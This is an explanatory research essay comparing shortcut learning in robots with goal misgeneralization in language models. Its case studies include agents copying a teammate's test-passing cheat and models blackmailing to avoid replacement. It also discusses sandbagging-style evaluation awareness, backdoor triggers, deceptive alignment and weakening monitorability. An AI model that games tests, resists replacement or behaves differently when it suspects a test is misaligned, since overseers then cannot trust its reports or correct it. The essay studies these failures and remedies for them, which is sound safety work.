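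Examples in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice were much less like the test, but three million tokens of them achieved as much as about 85 million tokens of the near-copies of the test. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's written principles. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

The advice might have worked because it taught reasons, or because the rewritten answers were better in other ways. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested a much simpler habit. They trained a small model on mathematics problems whose final answers were in a box, then asked it about other subjects:

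| Training answers | Boxed answers on other subjects |
|---|---|
| Boxed answer only | 10.3% |
| Boxed answer, plus "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| Boxed answer, plus a neutral sentence about the question | 62.5% |

The stated rule helped most, but a sentence that never mentioned boxes also had a large effect, which the researchers can't explain. Other neutral sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%. We therefore can't yet assume that every gain from added text comes from the reason it states. Reasons can also strengthen bad behavior. Models trained on more explicit arguments for their own continued operation argued harder against being shut down. In a further experiment based on Li and colleagues' setup, later training on ordinary data could erase the good behavior.

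Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the test. They suspect that a model without enough relevant safety training falls back on what it learned about AI from text, including science fiction. OpenAI studies the same concern in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* and calls the possible result self-fulfilling misalignment.

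OpenAI's main evidence that good behavior spreads comes from rewarding traits rather than explaining them. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), researchers added a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 other tests than a model that had the same amount of reinforcement learning without those conversations. When the added conversations were all about health, behavior also improved on other subjects, including on measures of deception and cheating.

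In October 2026, OpenAI revised its public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document and is testing new ways to teach its values.

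### Cheating after seeing a teammate cheat

A demonstration can change a model's behavior without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to pass a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete properly. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code. In most experiments, code that passed the visible tests was automatically labeled as accepted.

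Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of this gap could arise because certain problems invite cheating more than others. But Vaid also controlled what the record contained, and adding one accepted cheat still had a large effect:

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
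|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Luna's starting rate was high because telling lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests was enough to make 30 out of 68 cheat.

Rejecting the cheat only partly stopped agents from copying it. An AI reviewer that checked the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat copied the approach. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater.

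Vaid proposes two explanations, which may both be right. The first is that an accepted cheat suggests the rule doesn't really apply, and agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. The second is that it gives agents a working method for passing a test that no honest program can pass. The second explanation better explains why agents copied rejected cheats.

Warnings worked well if they came early. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied a cheat already recorded as accepted. Behavior also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

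Cheating carried over to a new problem if the conversation continued. When agents had no teammates' work to copy, the cheating rate was 70% among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the next problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

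### What changes between robots and language models

Shortcut learning in robots also begins with data that fits more than one explanation, and training picks one. The similarities and differences are easiest to see with the robot that reaches beside the bowl:

| | Robot arm | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The cup is always just right of the bowl | Ordinary requests always get insecure code |
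| Explanations that fit | Go to the cup, or to the place beside the bowl | Plant flaws in code, or be malicious in general |
| What favors one of them | Mainly which feature is easier to extract from the images | Also which characters and motives were common in earlier training |
| What would separate them | Moving the bowl | Adding examples of good conduct outside programming |
| Where a wrong pick shows | Scenes with a bowl | Conversations on almost any subject |

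The last row matters most for safety. A wrong rule about a bowl doesn't affect how a robot opens drawers, but a character learned from text includes ways of behaving in situations that no demonstration covered. A robot model that starts from a language model may share some of this risk, though the robot failures described earlier stayed close to the recorded tasks.

Adding variety to the training data can therefore have opposite effects, depending on which explanation the new data contradicts. When Xing and colleagues filmed a third object from both cameras, the camera rule no longer fit the data. Bad examples from several domains contradict the narrow explanation, that the model should misbehave only in code, but not the broad one.

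Context also matters more for language models. Changing the stated reason for a piece of code can change what a model learns from it, whereas a robot arm trained by behavioral cloning gets no information about why its teacher went around a laptop.

### Are these goals?

Some of these cases might count as goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' broad definition, since the models remain capable and act consistently with an unintended aim. The obstacle criterion is harder to meet, because one malicious answer in a conversation doesn't show whether the model would look for another way to cause harm if someone stopped it.

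Several findings suggest that models learn traits or habits instead of goals. A model with a misalignment rate of 27.7% still gave acceptable answers most of the time, which would be odd if it were steadily pursuing harm, unless it was hiding its aim. Inoculated models behave well or badly depending on the system prompt. In Vaid's experiments, the effect of having seen a cheat accepted largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only notes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should explain emergent misalignment by how training data generalizes and avoid treating language models like people, which would make "malicious character" a convenient name for a pattern in text.

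The cheating itself looks more like goal pursuit. The faulty test made it impossible to pass honestly, and agents wrote original code to get around it. But a third of them cheated even after seeing a reviewer reject the cheat, which should have stopped nearly all of them if they were aiming for acceptance. They may have been aiming only to pass the visible tests, or following the example they were shown.

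A model that blackmails someone to avoid being replaced also seems to be getting around an obstacle. But in many of these tests the instructions give the model a strong goal, so its persistence doesn't show that training created one. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats the situation as the opening of a dramatic story. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A change in the character the model is playing explains this more easily than a fixed goal does.

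A better test would put a security scanner between the user and a model trained on insecure code. If the scanner rejected the usual flaw, a model with only a habit might submit the same code again or fix it. A model that tried subtler flaws, and found other ways to harm the user if the scanner caught them all, would have a goal in the demanding sense.

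## Whether the robotics remedies can align general agents

Suppose a developer ran the scanner test and found an agent that kept looking for new ways to plant flaws. The obvious remedy is the one roboticists use for an arm that misses the cup. The agent works, a teacher supplies the right action wherever it goes wrong, and the developer retrains it. DAgger and live correction both follow this pattern, and both assume that

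- the teacher knows the right action wherever the learner goes,
- mistakes can be undone,
- training reaches the situations that matter, and
- a policy that takes the right actions has the right goal.

Each of these is easier to defend for an arm that folds laundry than for an agent that runs a company's servers.

### Teachers who know less than the learner

Teachers can do most of the tasks they teach robots. Almost anyone can recognize a badly folded shirt and fold it again, although Laskey's students struggled to name the right command when they weren't controlling the robot arm. Language-model agents have often learned from stronger models, but the strongest model can't learn this way.

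A teacher who makes more mistakes than the learner can make the learner less accurate. Suppose every decision has two options, the agent chooses correctly 90% of the time, the teacher chooses correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 26% of decisions, and the agent is right in 69% of those disagreements. Training the agent to match the teacher's labels would pull its accuracy down toward 80%.

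Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise work they couldn't do themselves. One model might criticize another's answer, two models might argue opposite sides of a question, or software might split a large job into parts that a person can check. These methods rely on checking being easier than doing the work. In the example, a person with such help would only have to decide whether the agent or the teacher is right when they disagree. If the person picks the right side 85% of the time, overall accuracy rises to 94%. If the person does so only 60% of the time, it falls to 88%, so the developer would do better not to correct the agent.

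The person has to settle more than 69% of the disagreements between agent and teacher correctly to be of any use, and this figure rises as the agent improves. With the same teacher and an agent that is right 99% of the time, the threshold is 96%. The person would also never review decisions on which the agent and teacher make the same mistake.

Some recent results on checking agents' work are encouraging. The 2026 chip-testing agents outperformed their teacher using a simulator that scored their work, and the AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments caught nearly every cheat. But many agents copied the rejected cheats, so catching an error doesn't guarantee that the correction will work.

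Someone also has to notice the error. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The monitor is typically another advanced model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

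This objection therefore applies to DAgger in its original form, where the teacher supplies actions. It is weaker where the teacher only judges results and the results are easy to check, as with a folded shirt or a program that has to pass good tests. Nobody has an equally easy way to check whether a company's strategy or a piece of safety research is sound.

### Asking when candidate teachers disagree

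As with the spilled cup, DAgger is limited when a mistake can't be undone. If an agent has already sent a payment, a label showing what it should have done comes too late. Most of the theory of imitation learning avoids this problem by letting the learner start afresh in each episode. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops that assumption. Its learner never restarts, even for training, so it has to ask for help before it makes a mistake.

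The learner starts with a list of candidate models of the teacher, each with a prior weight. At every step, it does the following:

1. If the teacher chose the last action, multiply each candidate's weight by the probability it gave to that action. The learner's own actions don't count as evidence.
2. Rank the candidates by weight. Keep a candidate if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses.
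3. For each possible action, take the lowest probability that any of the remaining candidates gives it.
4. Choose an action with these probabilities. If the candidates disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1. The learner uses the leftover probability, θ, to ask the teacher, who then chooses the action.

Step 1 avoids the mistake Ortega and colleagues described, in which a cloned agent treats its own guesses as if an informed teacher had made them.

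In the laptop example, the recordings fitted both goal A, keeping the cup away from the laptop, and goal B, keeping it away from the middle of the counter. In the original layout, both candidates predict the detour, so the robot takes it without asking. Then someone moves the laptop into the path of the detour. If candidate A now gives the straight route a probability of 95% and candidate B gives the detour 95%, the lowest probability either candidate gives each route is 5%, so the robot asks the teacher with probability 90%. Each time the teacher goes straight, the odds in favor of A rise by a factor of 19. If the two candidates started level and α is 0.001, the robot drops B from its list after three such answers. A cloned policy might have carried the cup over the laptop without warning.

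The learner is cautious because it takes the lowest probability. As long as the true model of the teacher is on the list, the learner never gives an action a higher probability than the teacher would. If we also count the actions that the teacher chooses when asked, the total probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times the teacher's. If the values of θ add up to no more than 5 during a run, no outcome can be more than e⁵, or about 150, times as likely as under the teacher. A disaster that the teacher would cause once in a billion runs would then happen at most about once in 7 million runs.

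Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also limit how much the learner asks. If |A| is the number of possible actions, then

expected value of Σ θ³ ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12), summed over all future steps

The sum has infinitely many terms but is finite, so the learner asks less and less often. Another theorem combines these results to show that events that are extremely unlikely when the teacher acts remain unlikely when the learner acts.

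The bounds are far too loose for practical use. One easy case has two candidates of equal weight, two possible actions and α = 0.005, which keeps the true model on the list with 99% probability. Over 100 steps in this case, the last theorem gives no useful limit unless the teacher's own chance of causing the event is below about 10⁻⁹²⁰⁰.

In a small simulation, the algorithm did much better than this. The learner took over from a travel agency employee who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and it had 531,441 candidate models of the employee. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average. If the candidates start with equal weights, the formula above gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this case. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

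The guarantee also requires that the true model of the teacher be among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many settings. It further requires that the world respond to an action the same way whoever takes it, a condition that would fail if, for example, a client resented getting emails from a machine.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that asks a mentor for help when it meets something unlike anything the mentor has dealt with. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The agent's score is the product of these probabilities, so small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has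 only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps.

Their first, negative result is that in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. For example, the possible situations might divide into 10,000 regions of equal size. In each region one of two actions is safe, and the mentor's answer in one region reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the regions and has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. If one wrong choice in 40,000 leads to catastrophe on average, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

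To do better, the agent has to be able to generalize. Plaut and colleagues assume that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as copying what the mentor would do in this one. They also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if no mistake were fatal. Their algorithm then works like this:

1. Keep a weighted list of candidate policies. At random moments, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of the candidates that got the answer wrong.
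2. At other times, pick a candidate according to its weight and look at the action it proposes.
3. Find the most similar past situation in which the mentor took that action. If it isn't similar enough, ask.
4. Otherwise, take the action.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. If the agent takes T steps and each situation is described by n features, the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of questions grows in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps and one feature, the formulas give a gap of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With ten features, they give a gap of 0.52 and about 720,000 questions, so the agent would be asking most of the time and the guarantee would still be weak.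 A situation in an office or a kitchen probably takes more than ten features to describe.

The paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when its actions permanently change the situations it faces later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that it can in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The agent's total shortfall in reward and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, and it never has to be reset. So irreversible mistakes don't make safe learning impossible in principle. The difficulty is that the agent has to recognize unfamiliar situations.

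### Confident agents that ask too late

An agent with a wrong goal may be confident when it should ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained an agent as in the original experiment and then moved the coin. The mentor was a second agent trained with the coin in random places. The first agent asked for help when it was less sure of its next action than it had usually been in training, and the mentor then chose the action.

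Help improved the agent's results even when it asked rarely. But across 1,000 levels and five measures of uncertainty, the agent mostly asked after it reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there. It seldom asked when it came to the coin, the one thing that had changed.

The researchers then tried a program that detects unusual observations, which worked better, especially when it monitored the agent's internal activity instead of the screen. But asking the mentor at random moments worked about as well and clearly beat the five measures based on the agent's uncertainty. Random questions also come early in a level, when the mentor can still guide the agent to the coin.

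To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained separate policies on the test levels to decide when to ask. One received the screen image and asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another received only the agent's internal activity and asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges, where the coin often lay. Both did very well, but the second apparently had no information about where the coin was. The agent had never needed to tell coins from scenery, because running right had always been enough.

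This is a serious problem for any rule that relies on unfamiliarity. Plaut's similarity check would work in CoinRun only if it took the coin's position into account, and the network seems to have discarded that information. Disagreement between networks, the warning sign in Kelly and colleagues' car, has the same weakness. When Gerigk and colleagues swapped the camera angles, π0, π0.5 and MiniVLA nearly always made the same mistake, so a robot that compared their outputs would rarely have asked for help.

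Developers can still have an agent ask for approval before certain kinds of actions, such as sending money or deleting a database, however confident it is. They don't need to measure the agent's uncertainty to do this, but someone has to list the actions in advance, and a person who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

### Situations that training never reaches

DAgger collects labels only for situations the learner encounters during training. If a situation comes up once in a million tasks, 10,000 training runs have about a 1% chance of including it, but an agent that handles ten million tasks a day will encounter it about ten times a day.

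Training doesn't have to cover every case, though. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread evenly over the last fifth of each level, and the agent then collected coins anywhere in the level. This modest variation was enough because it separated the two goals. Someone could deal with the bowl beside the cup in the same way, by moving it a little to either side in a few demonstrations.

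These remedies depend on knowing what to vary. Langosco and colleagues knew that the coin and the wall always appeared together because they had arranged it. A robotics engineer can look around the kitchen and make a reasonable list of objects to move. For a general agent, the list would include how much money is involved, the chance of being caught, whether the user is an expert, and too many other things to name.

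Developers can stage rare situations with fake emails and fake bank accounts, which is cheaper than staging accidents with a real robot. But models may treat these situations as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice. A correction given in a staged emergency may therefore fail to carry over to a real one. This objection applies mainly to general agents, because a robot arm does not recognize that it is being tested.

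### Right actions from a wrong goal

Even if the teacher is always right, no mistake is fatal and training covers a great deal, two policies could agree on every labeled situation and differ elsewhere. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that this could be dangerous when the teacher is a person who plans. A flexible model that favors simple explanations and learns to predict human decisions should learn something like human planning, because planning produces those decisions. But it is unlikely to learn exactly the same process, and a planner with a slightly different aim might seek things that help with almost any aim, such as money or control.

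Krueger gives the example of a model that imitates a person who plans over a limited period, but learns to plan without the limit. Suppose an agent has a password it no longer needs. Keeping it takes 1 point of effort now and brings 0.1 points of convenience in every later week. A person who looks four weeks ahead gives it up, since 0.4 is less than 1, while a planner with no time limit keeps it. The two would agree on every decision whose effects end within four weeks, which might be nearly all the decisions in the data.

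If the learner kept the password during training, DAgger would help, because the teacher would label that situation "give it up". That label rules out planners that look more than ten weeks ahead, but not one that looks eight weeks ahead, twice as far as the person. Correcting that planner would take another situation with different numbers, because a label rules out only the goals that would lead to a different action in the labeled situation.

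Krueger is unsure how much this matters, and gives some reasons for doubt. The person may know things the model doesn't, in which case the model may learn something quite unlike planning. Small errors in the imitation may be harmless. Developers could choose kinds of models that can't easily plan.

Another reply is that people constantly reveal their limits in the data. Suppose a model of a person as a perfect planner takes 100 fewer bits to describe than a realistic model, so a learner that favors simplicity initially assigns it 2¹⁰⁰ times the probability. Suppose also that people take the best action 80% of the time, as the realistic model predicts, while the perfect-planner model predicts 99%. On average, about 160 recorded decisions are then enough to cancel this advantage, and developers have many more. The argument is weaker for limits that people rarely reveal, such as how many weeks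 ahead they look.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) go further in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which examines six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction and concludes that all six fail. One is Krueger's. Another, which Hubinger and colleagues made in 2019, concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model with its own goal behaves as its trainers want until it no longer needs to. Christiano raised a related possibility in 2016, that a predictor might come to rely on a hypothesis containing an agent that predicts accurately only to gain influence. Recorded decisions cannot count as evidence against such an agent, however many there are, because it deliberately makes the mistakes a human would.

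Cohen had presented the 2021 algorithm as a formal solution to the inner alignment problem, the problem of ensuring that a trained system pursues the goal its developers trained it for. The algorithm deals with pretenders without having to identify them. Suppose one candidate has copied the teacher perfectly for a year and now gives a high probability to emptying a bank account. The true model of the teacher gives that action a probability near zero, so the lowest probability among the candidates is near zero, and the learner asks the teacher what to do. The teacher's answer then counts heavily against the pretender.

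But this solution can require many questions. If the list contains a thousand pretenders that would each stop imitating the teacher on a different day, the learner may need a thousand questions to eliminate them. Cohen and colleagues discuss such a case, in which each step eliminates only one rival. Recording many demonstrations first usually raises the true model's weight relative to its rivals, but not relative to a pretender that matches the teacher throughout the recordings. The limit on the number of questions also rises steeply with the teacher's complexity. If each extra bit of description halves a candidate's prior weight, a teacher who takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Since α has to be smaller still, the limit exceeds 2⁴⁰⁰.

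Another objection is that nobody trains models this way. Fine-tuning produces a single network, with no ranked alternatives to compare it with. Training several networks is only a rough substitute, since they may all learn the same shortcut. After imitation, developers also usually add reinforcement learning to surpass the teacher, and the argument that imitation is safe doesn't cover what the model learns from that step.

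Krueger's argument therefore looks weak when the model has plenty of ordinary human decisions to learn from, and stronger for aims that the data hardly tests. A pretender is still possible, but it needs both an accurate model of the teacher and a goal of its own, so it may be harder to learn than plain imitation. All the objections to the 2021 algorithm as a practical remedy still apply. The algorithm's lasting contribution is the idea that a learner can be safe without knowing which goal is right, if it detects when the plausible goals conflict.

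### Removing a goal or hiding it

Correction may stop the bad behavior without removing the goal behind it. The closest experiments don't show whether this happens. Trinh and colleagues never retrained their agent on the mentor's actions. The agents that learned to collect coins anywhere had trained with varied coin positions from the start, so they had no established goal for a correction to remove.

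The robotics remedies may have mixed results for general agents. Gerigk's retrained robots followed their instructions much more often, although the camera angle was still easy to read from their image features. But Tan and colleagues trained a language model that misbehaved only when its input contained a secret trigger, so a model can learn to behave well in one context and badly in another.

An experiment in CoinRun could test whether correction replaces an agent's wrong goal. An experimenter could take an agent that already runs to the wall, retrain it with an expert's labels only on levels with a blue background, and then move the coin on levels with other backgrounds. If the agent went for the coin there too, the correction probably replaced the old goal. If it went for the coin on blue levels but still ran to the wall on the others, it kept the old goal and learned where not to act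 on it. The same design would work for a language model, with corrections in conversations about code and tests in conversations about everything else.

| Assumption | Robots | General agents | Best reply to the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher knows the right action | Usually true if the person has the controls | Fails once the agent is better than its teacher | Judge results, where checking them is cheap |
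| Mistakes can be undone | Often true, except for spills and breakages | Often true of code, rarely of payments or leaks | Ask first, and always before listed actions |
| Training reaches what matters | True if someone thinks to move the bowl | Too many rare cases, and models may recognize tests | Vary whatever separates the likely goals |
| Right actions mean the right goal | Doubtful, but most failures look like habits | Doubtful, and a wrong goal could do more harm | Ask when plausible goals disagree, and test where they conflict |
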